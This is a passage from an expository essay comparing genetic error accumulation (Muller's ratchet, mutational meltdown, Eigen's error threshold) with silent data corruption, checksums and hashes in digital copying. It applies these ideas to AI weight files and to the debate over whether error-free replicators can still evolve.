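A population can lose its fittest genotype through Muller's ratchet or by crossing the error threshold. Above the threshold, the master sequence would disappear even from an infinite population. In the ratchet, the fittest class leaves enough correct copies to maintain itself on average and disappears only through random fluctuations in its numbers, so its loss is less likely in a larger population.

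Once a population on the single-peak landscape has lost its master sequence, its fitness cannot fall further, because all the mutants are equally fit. Muller's ratchet, by contrast, can keep reducing fitness as long as the genome has working parts left to damage.

### Mutational meltdown

Haigh's model keeps the population at N no matter how unfit its members become. Lynch and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, each adult produces R offspring, an offspring with n mutations survives with probability (1 − s)^n, and the environment has room for K adults. If more than K offspring survive, random deaths reduce them to K.

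A population that starts without mutations goes through three phases. Mutations accumulate quickly at first, because individuals are so alike that selection has little variation to act on. As variation builds up, accumulation slows to a steady rate. This second phase lasts until the average chance of survival falls to 1/R, when adults no longer replace themselves and the population begins to shrink. In the third phase, the shrinking population makes chance stronger and selection weaker, so harmful mutations accumulate faster and the population shrinks further. Lynch and colleagues call this feedback, which ends in extinction, a *mutational meltdown*.

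*Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet in the diploid Amazon molly* gives the number of clicks needed to start a meltdown as ln(1/R)/ln(1 − s). With R = 10 offspring per adult and s = 0.01, that is about 229 clicks. Increasing R tenfold, to 100, only doubles the number to about 458.

A larger population may not gain much time either. In *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns*, Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger (1993) simulated populations with U = 0.5 and s = 0.01. Those with room for 8 individuals lasted 197 generations on average, and those with room for 512 lasted about 1,300. The simulated populations started without mutations and faced no other causes of death, so real populations with the same mutation rate and selection would presumably die out sooner. Lynch and colleagues conclude that strictly asexual lineages are unlikely to last more than a few thousand generations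 unless they are large enough for back or compensating mutations to rescue them.

The size of s has no effect on the load in an infinite population, but it strongly affects how quickly a finite population goes extinct. In the simulations with room for 512 individuals, extinction took about 9,500 generations when each mutation reduced fitness by 0.1 percent, but only 428 when each reduced it by 10 percent. Lethal mutations die with their carriers and cannot accumulate, so Hintze's unpadded program, in which every copying error was lethal, could not undergo the ratchet. Extinction is quickest at an intermediate value of s, usually 0.1 or less in populations of more than a few hundred.

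Imperfect repair can be worse than none. If a repair system turns lethal damage into mild damage, the individual survives but passes on a mutation that selection removes less efficiently. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, unless repair is nearly perfect, a large asexual population may do better in the long run if its damaged individuals die.

### Two laboratory tests

In 1990 Lin Chao tested the ratchet on φ6, the bacterial virus that Burch and Chao later used to study fitness decline. RNA viruses such as φ6 make many copying errors, so the effect should appear quickly. Chao grew 20 lineages on plates of bacteria, where the descendants of a single virus form a visible spot called a plaque. Chao started each new growth cycle from one plaque, so every lineage was repeatedly reduced to a single virus.

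After 40 cycles, the lineages were on average about 22 percent less fit than their ancestor. Beneficial, back and compensating mutations had evidently not offset the harmful ones.

Andersson and Hughes (1996) ran a similar test on *Salmonella typhimurium*, a bacterium whose DNA copying is much more accurate. They kept 444 lineages going for about 1,700 generations, repeatedly restarting each from a single cell. About 1 percent of the lineages ended up growing noticeably more slowly. Others may have picked up mutations with effects too small to show in their growth. The effect was much weaker, as the theory predicts for a lower U, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to compare their rates directly.

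Restarting a lineage from one individual nearly eliminates selection. The virus or cell the experimenter picks becomes the entire best class, whatever mutations it carries, and selection can act only during the growth between transfers. The experiments therefore show that the decay occurs when chance is strong, but they provide little evidence of how fast the ratchet turns in large populations.

### How asexual species avoid decay

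The Amazon molly is an all-female fish that reproduces by cloning. All living Amazon mollies descend from a single cross between two other species more than 100,000 years ago, although simulations of Muller's ratchet had predicted that the species would go extinct within 10,000 years. In *Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species*, Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) compared the molly's genome with those of its two parent species. The molly had accumulated mutations faster than the parent species, but its genes showed almost no sign of weaker selection against harmful changes.

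Their proposed explanation is *gene conversion*, in which a cell overwrites a stretch of one chromosome with the matching stretch of its partner. If only one of the two has a harmful mutation, conversion either removes the mutation or copies it to the other chromosome. Removing it recreates a less damaged genotype, which ordinary cloning cannot do. Converted stretches cover about 6 percent of an average molly's genome.

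Refractor's *This all-female fish species reproduces without sex by cloning itself* reports that conversion restored the original sequence 10.6 times as often as it spread a new mutation. Ricemeyer told the magazine that conversion happens at random and can make things worse as well as better. Selection among the resulting lineages presumably explains much of the difference.

Gene conversion may not be common enough to protect most asexual species. Kopčak and Hartfield (2026), in *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion Are Needed to Effectively Purge Deleterious Mutations*, simulated populations of 5,000. Conversion removed harmful mutations effectively only at rates above about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per site per generation, although a tenth of that rate could stop them from accumulating. Most measured rates are between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, but there are few measurements, and one estimate for rice is much higher.

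Some asexual species show genetic decay. Müller, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate*, studied 579 genes in a whiptail lizard that reproduces without males. Most showed no clear difference from the same genes in the lizard's sexual relatives. Of the 102 that did, 84 had a higher proportion of protein-changing mutations in the asexual lineage, a sign of weaker selection. In the team's simulations, asexual reproduction produced this pattern only when the asexual population was also smaller. Large populations may explain why some ancient asexual mites show no decay.

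Even a little genetic exchange may stop the ratchet. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation even in apomictic polyploid plants* models a population of 1,000 plants that reproduce mostly by asexual seed. Without recombination, the ratchet clicks once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the calculation method and the strength of selection. A recombination rate of 6 percent restores the best class within one generation.

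Bacteria can achieve something similar by taking up DNA from dead cells. That DNA has more harmful mutations on average than the DNA of living cells, so most of the exchange is harmful. But it sometimes replaces a damaged gene with a working one, and in the model of *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, these replacements stop the ratchet if they happen often enough. In all of these cases, the population survives because it can rebuild a genotype it would otherwise have lost permanently.

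### Perfect copying and saved originals

If copying makes no errors, U is zero. Mean fitness at equilibrium is then e⁰, or 1, so there is no mutation load. The best class has N e⁰ = N members, which is the whole population, and the chance that all of them mutate at once is zero. This holds even for a population of one, so the ratchet cannot turn and copying errors cannot cause a meltdown.

Perfect copying does not protect a good genotype that is still rare. If a population begins with a mixture of types, the fittest may by chance leave no copies, and accurate copying of the others will not bring it back. By the approximation Yudkowsky gives, a single individual with a 1 percent advantage has about a 98 percent chance of leaving no lasting line of descendants. But only the differences present at the start can be lost this way. The losses stop once every member of the population is the same,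 whereas in an ordinary ratchet new harmful mutations keep arising.

Saving an undamaged original and making every copy from it can also keep errors from accumulating, even when copying is imperfect. The accumulation depends on the number of copying steps between the original and the latest copy. In a chain of n steps without selection, the expected number of harmful errors is nU, and the chance that the last copy has none is e^(−nU).

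Suppose U, the average number of new harmful errors per copy, is 0.01. If each copy serves as the template for the next, the thousandth has ten harmful errors on average and only about one chance in 22,000 of having none. If all thousand are made directly from the original, each one, including the thousandth, has a 99 percent chance of having none. If the original and all existing copies are each copied once per round, 20 rounds yield about a million copies. None is more than 20 steps from the original, so even the most distant has only 0.2 harmful errors on average.

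Microbiologists use the same method when they freeze a sample of an ancestral strain and return to it for later experiments. It works only while the original stays intact. If someone replaces a decaying original with a copy, errors can accumulate again, but only with each replacement. A saved original also doesn't protect a series of AI models that each learn from the previous model's outputs, because nobody is copying the original.

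Returning to the original discards useful errors along with harmful ones. To keep an improvement, someone has to save the improved version as a new original, including any harmful errors it has picked up.

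## Error rates of digital copying and the checks that remove them

Computers make copying errors too. Memory chips flip bits, cables pick up noise, and faulty software writes data to the wrong place. Most of these errors never reach the finished copy, because hardware and software detect them and either repair the data or copy it again. Engineers call an error that gets through without warning *silent corruption*. The rate of silent corruption determines how close a computer comes to perfect copying, where U, the expected number of errors per copy, is zero.

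### Measured error rates

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tested its computers for silent corruption in 2007, when it expected its new collider to produce about 15,000 terabytes of data the following year. A test program wrote a 2-gigabyte file with a known pattern of bits to disk, read the file back and compared the two. *Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) reports that the program ran on about 3,500 computers and found about 1,000 incidents in 41,000 terabytes of traffic, or about one per 41 terabytes. The incidents occurred on only about 170 of the computers.

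Some incidents changed just one or two bits, usually because of bad memory. In one file, a byte that should have been 00110011 came back as 00100010. Other incidents replaced whole blocks of 64 kilobytes with data from an earlier round of the test.

Later publications give different figures for the error rate that CERN found. Rynge, Vahi and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Protection for Scientific Workflow Data*, put it at about 10⁻⁷, while Borrill (2026), in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. Both figures are fractions of bytes rather than bits, and they come from different tests. The lower one comes from writing test files and reading them back. In six months CERN's computers wrote about 97,000 terabytes, of which 128 megabytes were permanently corrupt.

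The higher figure comes from a check of CERN users' files. According to StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007), 22 of 33,700 files were corrupt, or about 1 in 1,500. The files held 8.7 terabytes, and the byte error rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷ (the article leaves out the minus sign). At that rate, the 22 corrupt files contained about 2.6 megabytes of bad data, or roughly 120 kilobytes each, so the damage must have come mostly in large blocks.

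Real files may have done worse than test files because they pass through more equipment. At CERN, moving one byte from the network to a disk took six memory operations, and each could introduce an error. A single fault can also cause most of the errors recorded. In one five-week stage of the disk test, 80 percent of about 500 errors came from a bug in the way one make of disk worked with one make of controller. CERN fixed it by updating the built-in software of 3,000 disks.

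A much larger sample comes from customers of the storage company NetApp. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, studied 1.53 million disks over 41 months. NetApp's systems store a checksum, a short number computed from the data, with every 4-kilobyte block and recompute it whenever they read the block. The researchers counted about 400,000 mismatches, none of which the disks had reported.

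Those mismatches came from only 3,855 disks, which made up 0.86 percent of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.065 percent of the enterprise ones. At least half of the affected disks had three mismatches or fewer, but one had 33,000. The mismatches often affected neighbouring blocks, and mismatches on different disks in the same system were also related. Storage errors are therefore far from independent, but Eigen's formula assumes independent errors.

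Networks also introduce errors. Shannigrahi and Partridge report in *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet* that over four years of transfers on ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, 1 file in 121 arrived with the wrong checksum. These files had all passed the network's own checks, but a final check on the whole file caught them. The figure therefore shows how often the network's checks miss errors, and the rate of undetected corruption after the final check is far lower.

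Some of those mismatches may not be corruption. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (Zheng, Kordas and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of four years of logs from Globus, a file transfer service for scientists. The analysis found one failed check per 1.26 terabytes but could not distinguish corrupt data from a file edited during the transfer. The ESnet figure appears to come from the same analysis. If so, it is an upper limit on the corruption rate.

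Rynge and colleagues observed a lower rate in a project that processed telescope images. They detected 48 errors in 120,000 computing jobs, or about one per 2,500 transfers, and called the result anecdotal because it came from so few runs. Newer measurements are scarce, and for storage and network transfer, Zheng and colleagues in 2025 and Borrill in 2026 both still relied on data from 2018 or earlier.

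### Error-correcting codes, checksums and hashes

A digital file, like DNA, consists of discrete symbols. A circuit that receives a slightly weak 1 passes on a full-strength 1, so small disturbances disappear at each step instead of adding up, as they do when someone copies an audio tape from another copy. Only a disturbance large enough to make a 1 look like a 0 causes an error.

*Error-correcting codes* correct many of the remaining errors. They add extra bits that let the receiver work out which bits have changed. Suppose the data are four bits in a square, with 1 0 in the top row and 1 1 in the bottom row. The sender adds a parity bit to each row and column to make its number of ones even. The parity bits are 1 and 0 for the two rows, and 0 and 1 for the two columns.

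If noise turns the top right bit into a 1, the top row and the right column both have an odd number of ones. Only the top right bit belongs to both, so the receiver changes it back. If both bits in the top row flip, that row still has an even number of ones, but both columns have an odd number. The receiver can then detect an error but can't locate the row that contains it.

Servers use more efficient codes of this kind in their memory, which usually correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. CERN's tests found three uncorrectable double-bit errors on 1,300 computers in three months. RAID arrays apply the same idea by spreading data and recovery information over several disks. When a NetApp system finds a block with the wrong checksum, it can usually rebuild the block from the other disks. It also reads all its disks about once every two weeks to find damaged blocks before a second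 fault makes them unrecoverable.

The square doubles the length of the message, but a good code needs far fewer extra bits. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites the noisy-channel theorem, a basic result of information theory. According to the theorem, a sender can make the chance of error in a long enough message as small as desired by adding a fixed proportion of extra bits. Without a code, the chance of a correct copy is q^L, which shrinks as the message gets longer. The theorem makes assumptions about how errors depend on one another. The best modern codes come close to the limit the theorem sets.

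*Checksums* detect errors but do not correct them. The sender transmits the checksum along with the data, and the receiver computes it again and compares the two. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers on the internet, adds up the data in 16-bit pieces. If two pieces change places, the sum stays the same and the error goes unnoticed. An ideal 16-bit checksum would miss 1 random error in 65,536. Shannigrahi and Partridge note that in some cases TCP's checksum does no better than an ideal 10-bit one, which would miss 1 in 1,024.

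A *cyclic redundancy check*, or CRC, is a better checksum. It treats the data as one long number, divides it by a fixed divisor using special arithmetic, and keeps the remainder. A 32-bit CRC detects every burst of damage shorter than 32 bits. More extensive random damage has a 1 in 2³² (about 1 in 4.3 billion) chance of leaving the remainder unchanged.

Combining that with the ESnet figure, Shannigrahi and Partridge estimate that about 1 transfer in 520 billion (121 × 4.3 billion) would deliver a bad file that passes a 32-bit check. They point out that a single server at a large cloud provider can deliver about 44 billion files a year. If its transfers went wrong as often as ESnet's, it would deliver one undetected bad file about every 12 years.

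*Cryptographic hashes* are longer. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and a random corruption has a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, of producing the same hash. Shannigrahi and Partridge call hashes mediocre error checks because, unlike a CRC, a hash is not guaranteed to catch the most common kinds of error. The missing guarantee is a serious drawback in a short check but hardly matters at 256 bits. Hashes take longer to compute than CRCs, but they also protect against deliberate changes. Nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, although this is easy to do with a CRC.

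### What happens to a faulty copy

Detecting an error removes it only if the copy is then corrected or replaced. Globus computes a checksum while reading the original, writes the copy to its destination, then reads the copy back from storage and computes the checksum again. If the two checksums differ, Globus repeats the transfer. Reading the copy back takes extra time, but it catches errors that occur while the file is being written, which a check on the network data alone would miss.

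Rynge and colleagues tested this kind of protection by damaging data on purpose. They used Pegasus, a program that divides large scientific computations into jobs and checks the SHA-256 hash of each file before a job uses it. A second program altered some of the arriving packets (the small units of data a network carries) while keeping their TCP checksums valid. The team ran a 686-job computation five times at each error rate and allowed up to three attempts per job.

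With 1 packet in 10,000 damaged, all five runs finished after an average of 12 repeated jobs. At 1 in 5,000 only two runs finished, and at 1 in 2,000 none did. With more attempts allowed per job, runs could finish even at the higher rates. The damage caused delays and failed runs, but Pegasus kept the altered data out of the results.

In evolutionary terms, an unchecked faulty copy is a mutant that can itself serve as a template. A check lets the computer discard the faulty copy before anyone can copy it, much as a lethal mutation dies with its carrier. The original is still there, so the computer tries again, and the error only adds time. If 1 attempt in 121 fails, an accepted copy takes 1.008 attempts on average.

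The checks also take little computing time. In one computation of 1,000 jobs, Pegasus spent 14 minutes on hashes and nearly 18 days of computing time on everything else, an overhead of about 0.05 percent. The overhead is higher when a computer mostly moves files and does little with them, and it was about 7 percent in artificial test runs.

A check removes inherited errors only if the computer compares each copy's hash with the original's. A larger Pegasus computation, with more than 3.2 million transfers, shows why. It produced 331 hash mismatches. Over more than five hours, 171 of these came from one site and involved the same file with the same wrong hash. Rynge and colleagues suspect that a cache, a local store of frequently used files, held a corrupt copy that was sent out repeatedly.

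That corrupt file was in effect a heritable mutation, since every download reproduced the same error. Pegasus detected the error because it had recorded the correct hash before the file reached the cache. If the cache had computed a new hash from its own corrupt copy, every later download would have matched that hash.

If every copy in a chain has to match the original's 256-bit hash, the thousandth copy is practically as certain to be correct as the first, even if the original no longer exists. The remaining risk is mainly that the check itself is faulty, for example because the software has a bug or someone took the hash from the wrong file.

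Where a checksum is stored also affects which errors it can catch. NetApp's systems store it next to the data, where it can't catch a write that the disk reported but never made, because the old block still matches its old checksum. The systems therefore also record which file each block belongs to and its position in that file. CERN's tape archive stores checksums apart from the data and checks them every time a file moves (CERN, 2017).

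Even a perfect check cannot prevent data loss. One Pegasus user lost the results of more than ten years of processor time after a transfer tool failed but reported success. Pegasus then deleted the intermediate files, leaving only an empty output file. Rynge and colleagues cite this loss as one reason for adding hash checks. A check would have exposed the empty file while the data still existed, but someone would still have had to resend the data.

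### The error threshold for a weight file

Suppose an AI model has a trillion weights and stores each as a 16-bit number. Its weight file is then L = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits long, or 2 terabytes. Suppose also that people copy the intact model twice as often as any altered version, so σ = 2. Eigen's condition, U < ln σ, allows at most 0.69 errors per copy, which puts the threshold at

u = ln 2 / (1.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per bit

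If copying has an error rate of 10⁻¹² per bit and no further checks, each copy contains 16 errors on average. Only about 1 copy in 8.9 million is error-free, so selection cannot maintain the intact model. At 10⁻¹⁴ per bit, the average is 0.16 errors. About 85 percent of copies are error-free, and the intact model makes up 70 percent of the population at equilibrium.

These two rates match those Kelemen quotes from specifications for memory and desktop disks. The specified error rate for network links is higher, at 10⁻¹⁰. A file that passed through all three without being checked would have an error rate close to that of the network link.

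The measured rates lead to a similar conclusion. The next table shows how many incidents to expect in one 2-terabyte copy at each rate. The second row comes from a four-week check of 492 RAID arrays at CERN, which StorageMojo also reports.

| Measurement | Frequency | Incidents per 2-terabyte copy |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, test files written and read back | 1 per 41 terabytes | 0.05 |
| CERN, RAID arrays | 1 per 8 terabytes | 0.25 |
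| Globus, failed transfer checks | 1 per 1.26 terabytes | 1.6 |
| CERN, corrupt user files | 1 per 0.4 terabytes | 5 |

The last two rows exceed the limit of 0.69, although both may overstate the rate for a single copy. The Globus figure includes files that people edited during transfer, and CERN's user files may have passed through several copying steps. Still, ordinary equipment without a final check on the file could plausibly be on either side of the threshold.

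The table counts incidents rather than wrong bits because a single incident makes a copy faulty, whether it damages one bit or a whole block. At CERN's lower byte error rate, 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, a 2-terabyte copy would contain about 2,400 wrong bytes on average. If those errors come in blocks of 64 kilobytes, only about 1 copy in 27 is damaged, whereas Eigen's formula, which assumes independent errors, would predict practically no correct copies at the same average rate.

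The tolerable error rate is also higher because some errors are harmless. Only bits that affect how well the model does its job count towards L, and some bits in a weight file matter very little. If 1 bit in 100 mattered, the effective length would fall to 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits and the threshold would rise to about 4 × 10⁻¹² per bit. An error rate of 10⁻¹² per bit would then be below the threshold, with 0.16 harmful errors per copy. Harmless errors would still accumulate, so the file would keep changing even while selection preserved the model's performance.

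Weaker selection lowers the threshold. If people copied the intact model only 1 percent more often than altered versions, the threshold would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per bit, and even the desktop disk's specified error rate would exceed it. This case may be more realistic, since people are unlikely to notice a small loss of quality when choosing which copy to use.

Copying below the error threshold still introduces errors. At 0.16 errors per copy, a chain of 100 unchecked copies accumulates 16 errors on average unless selection removes some of them. A large file that relies on the storage medium alone therefore has a narrow margin of safety or none, but a final check makes the margin very wide.

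### Checking a file in pieces

Checking only the whole file is not enough if the raw error rate is high. A computer that averaged 16 errors per copy and discarded every faulty copy would need about 8.9 million attempts to produce a correct one. If the file were twice as long, it would need about 80 trillion. Discarding faulty copies would guarantee accuracy, but the time required would grow exponentially with the file's length.

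Dividing the file into pieces and checking each one separately solves this problem. If the 2 terabytes are split into 500,000 pieces of 4 megabytes, then at 10⁻¹² errors per bit, a piece arrives damaged about once in 31,000 attempts, and about 16 of the 500,000 fail. Resending those 16 adds 64 megabytes of traffic, or 0.003 percent of the file. A file twice as long would have about 32 failed pieces, and the extra traffic would still be 0.003 percent.

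Zheng and colleagues describe how Globus now divides a large file into chunks and computes a checksum for each while other chunks are still in transit, which also makes the transfer faster. Shannigrahi and Partridge propose a manifest, a list signed by the publisher with a CRC for every chunk. A computer could then fetch chunks from several sources at once and check them against the manifest, without having to trust those sources.

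Eigen found that the maximum length of a genotype is inversely proportional to its error rate per symbol. In a file whose pieces are checked separately, only the errors that a check misses matter. If an average of 16 pieces are damaged per copy and each piece has a 32-bit check, about 4 × 10⁻⁹ damaged pieces per copy go undetected, or one in every 270 million copies of the file. If each undetected piece counts as one error, the effective error rate is about 2 × 10⁻²² per bit. With σ = 2, Eigen's formula then gives a maximum length of about 370 million terabytes.

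Length still matters a little, because a file twice as long has twice as many pieces in which an error could go unnoticed. But adding one bit to each check halves the chance of missing an error, so the size of each check needs to grow only with the logarithm of the file's length. With 256-bit checks, no file that anyone could build would be long enough to make a missed error likely.

Cells also check their copies in small steps. The enzymes that copy DNA compare each new base with the template and remove many of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is limited, and Eigen's paradox arises because the genome has to encode the enzymes that do the checking. A weight file avoids the paradox because the checking program is separate from it, and the same short program works for files of any length.

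Eigen and Schuster's hypercycle also divided information into short pieces, but parasites could invade it. A file transfer program avoids this problem because it assembles the pieces from a fixed list and rejects anything not on it.

### Keeping a petabyte intact for a billion years

Files can also change while nobody is copying them. Finnveden and colleagues needed to know how long error correction could preserve a large file because they were studying whether an institution run by advanced AI could keep its goals fixed for millions of years or longer. In reply to a reader's question, they estimated how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) free of errors for a billion years.

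If computer memory has an error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, a single bit will flip more than five times on average over a billion years, and its chance of never flipping is about 0.4 percent. To correct such flips, a computer can store several copies of every bit and, once a day, reset all the copies of each bit to the majority value.

With three copies, a bit is lost only if two of them flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 7 × 10⁻²², per day. A billion years has 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the chance of losing a particular bit in that time is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about two million of them would be wrong after a billion years.

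With five copies, an error requires three copies of a bit to flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the daily chance is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³². Multiplying by the number of days and the number of bits gives about 0.0001 expected errors in the whole petabyte. The data therefore have about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving without error, and storing them takes five petabytes.

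The chance of failure grows with the cube of the error rate. If bits flipped ten times as often, the chance of at least one error would rise from 0.01 percent to about 9 percent. Less frequent repair also raises this chance, because errors have more time to coincide. With a reset every 30 days instead of every day, it would be about 8.5 percent. However, Finnveden and colleagues expect that storage designed for stability would have a much lower error rate than ordinary memory, and each additional copy greatly reduces the risk.

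The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. Errors on NetApp's disks were correlated, both within a disk and between disks in the same system, and the bug at CERN affected equipment of the same make throughout the computer centre. If a common fault had a one-in-a-trillion chance per day of changing three of the five copies at once, it would have about a 31 percent chance of doing so within a billion years. Majority voting protects against such a fault only if the copies are on equipment that does not fail in the same way at the same time.

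Finnveden and colleagues apply the independence assumption only to small hardware errors. For larger accidents, such as an earthquake or a mistaken deletion, they add complete backups in different parts of the world. If each of five sites has a 0.1 percent chance of losing its data on any day, and someone replaces a lost copy within a day, the chance that at least one site always has the data is about 99.96 percent. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes for one petabyte of data, so 96 percent of the storage is redundant. This much redundancy would be a heavy burden for all of a civilization's data but a small one for a few crucial files.

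The estimate also assumes that somebody supplies electricity and replaces worn-out hardware for the whole period. An ordinary disk left untouched for a billion years would lose all its magnetism, and a vote among five blank copies would recover nothing. The calculation shows only that random bit flips need not limit how long a maintained file can last.

A stored model is useful only if a computer can run it correctly, and processors make errors too. Borrill cites an analysis by Meta that found silent errors on about 1 in 1,000 of its machines, and gives an expected rate of one such error every one to two weeks in large AI training runs. If a processor miscalculates a weight and then saves it, a hash won't detect the error, because the hash will match the wrong value.

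The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1952 that a computer can be reliable even when its parts are not. In the simplest version, several copies of the hardware each carry out every step, and the next step uses the majority result. The parts that determine the majority can also fail, but a suitable design prevents these failures from spreading to most of the hardware. As with stored bits, the method works only if the parts fail rarely enough and for unrelated reasons.

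Each additional repetition of a step cuts the chance of a wrong majority by a roughly constant factor, so the number of repetitions needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A computation of a trillion steps needs about twice as many repetitions per step as one of a million. Finnveden and colleagues say that few computers use such methods today, because normal hardware is already reliable enough for most purposes.

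## Whether error-free copying ends undirected adaptation

Error-free copying stops Muller's ratchet by preventing harmful errors. It also prevents useful ones, which has led some writers to conclude that perfectly copied replicators would not evolve.

Complex adaptations build up over many generations, with each improvement resting on earlier ones, so they need a continuing supply of heritable variation. When a computer copies a replicator as a file, undirected variation comes from copying errors. Verified copying, which accepts a copy only if its hash matches the original's, removes those errors. By this argument, undirected adaptation should end once selection has sorted the types present at the start.

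*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* applies this reasoning to nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves. In it, Yudkowsky responds to Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely. Metzger thought that limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics were enough to create selection pressure. Yudkowsky argued that the resulting pressure could be close to zero.

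For complex adaptations to evolve, replicators must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce, and these differences must stay correlated. If the replicators are nearly identical, selection is weak even when their tiny differences predict reproduction perfectly. Offspring must also inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations, and new members must keep replacing much of the population. Nanodevices that consumed the whole Earth would run out of material for new copies, and Yudkowsky suggests that less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

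### Replicators designed not to evolve

Yudkowsky endorses a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt the instructions that a nanodevice passes on so that changing a single bit scrambles the entire decrypted output. A faulty copy would then be useless instead of slightly different, so no offspring could inherit a small change.

A scrambled file is practically random, and random files almost never work. Harris calculates that the number of different programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or loop forever.

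Encryption has this effect only if the designer chooses a method that makes the whole output depend on every bit. With some common methods, changing one bit of the encrypted file changes exactly one bit of the decrypted file, so mutations would be as small as before.

Freitas and Merkle want to prevent evolution for safety. They expect hardware that can evolve to gain capabilities faster than hardware that people plan, which makes evolvable hardware both tempting and dangerous. They suggest, among other measures, a checksum that works as an activation key. If the checksum of the instructions is wrong, the replicator stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. They see a natural parallel in *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that can recognize and delete foreign genes that have invaded its chromosomes.

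A commenter on Yudkowsky's article asks why a nanodevice would need encryption when a CRC or a fast hash would take less work. One reply is that a mutant might still work and reproduce if damage disables the check, whereas a device with a damaged decryption routine cannot read its instructions at all. The instructions might also change after the device is complete, so checking them once would not be enough.

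An error in a weight file cannot disable the program that checks copies, because that program is separate. The check will also catch bits that flipped in storage if the computer compares every new copy with the original file's hash.

Another commenter doubted that designers would accept encryption for long. A device that must constantly decrypt its instructions and cannot adapt to new threats is at a disadvantage against one without these burdens. For computer files, the first burden is small because hash checks take little computing time, but the loss of adaptation is potentially larger.

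Freitas and Merkle also favour brittle designs, in which small errors produce machines that do not work. They quote Yudkowsky's observation that evolved organisms are easy to evolve further, because each small step in their evolution left a working organism. Human designers make larger leaps and produce precise patterns that break easily. A random error in such a machine is unlikely to produce another working machine, let alone a better one.

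A weight file is not brittle in this way. Training produces it through a long series of small numerical adjustments, and many small changes to it leave the model working. Freitas and Merkle also cite evidence that redundancy in a genotype makes a replicator more evolvable, and large weight files are highly redundant. Protection against copying errors therefore has to come mainly from the check.

Accurate copying cannot end undirected adaptation by itself if replicators can exchange parts. In 1989, Merkle advised designers to leave sex out of artificial replicators because it contributes so much to evolution. If two replicators differ in 20 places, exchanges between them could produce about a million combinations (2²⁰) without any copying errors.

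### What selection can do with existing types

Even when copying is error-free, selection still raises mean fitness, by Fisher's theorem, until the fittest of the original types has taken over. The improvement can be large if the original types differ widely in fitness. If a developer releases ten versions of a model and people keep copying the one they like best, that version can replace the other nine without any copying errors.

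Selecting one type out of a billion supplies about 30 bits of information, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. If copying is error-free, selection then has nothing left to choose between, so the population gains those 30 bits only once. Yudkowsky notes that the complex features of a corporation can take hundreds of bits to specify. A population can accumulate that many if new errors arise in every generation. Without new errors, any further complexity must already have been present in the types it started with.

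A commenter objected that an important change need not involve any new complexity. For example, nanodevices might keep copying themselves until a separate circuit switches replication off. If a mutation disabled that circuit in one device and its offspring inherited the fault, a single step of selection could be disastrous. At one doubling per hour, that device would have about a million descendants after 20 hours and a trillion after 40, while the rest of the population stayed the same size.

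Verified copying would prevent this fault from arising as a copying error. It would not help if the faulty device was there from the start, for example because of a design mistake. Every descendant would then inherit the fault, and no later copying error could repair it.

The same commenter mentions the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of space colonists who use up resources to expand as fast as possible. Such colonists might be very rare at first and never become more complex, but selection could still make them dominant at the frontier.

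These examples narrow the argument but don't refute it. Yudkowsky's conditions are for complex adaptations, which need a long series of improvements, and error-free copying prevents copying errors from producing such a series. But a population that cannot develop complex adaptations can still change quickly and become dangerous.

### How many useful errors copying can supply

The amount of adaptation that verified copying prevents depends on how many useful errors there would be without it. The expected number per generation is

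useful errors = N × U × f

where N is the number of copies, U is the expected number of errors per copy, and f is the fraction of errors that raise fitness. N includes only copies that will themselves serve as templates, because an error in any other copy has no descendants. The encryption that Yudkowsky describes reduces f to practically zero, while a check on each copy reduces U.

The 2-terabyte weight file in the earlier example has a U of 0.16 if the error rate is 10⁻¹⁴ per bit and the copies are not checked. Nobody has measured f for such files. If it were one in a million, a million copies per generation would supply 0.16 useful errors, or about one every six generations. If each useful error gave a 1 percent advantage, only about 2 percent would spread, so one would become established about every 300 generations.

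A large population can make up for accurate copying. If U were a thousand times lower, a thousand times as many copies would produce the same number of mutations. Even at one mutation per 300 cell divisions, a bacterial culture in which a billion cells divide gains about 3 million mutations in one generation.

More copies help less when an improvement needs several errors in the same copy. At 10⁻¹⁴ errors per bit, a particular bit flips about once in 10¹⁴ copies, and two particular bits flip together about once in 10²⁸. If the error rate falls by a factor of a thousand, the single flip takes a thousand times as many copies, and the pair takes a million times as many.

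No population could be large enough to offset the accuracy of a long hash. The table shows the average number of copies of the 2-terabyte file needed to produce one useful error if f is one in a million.

| Copying method | Errors per accepted copy (U) | Copies per useful error |
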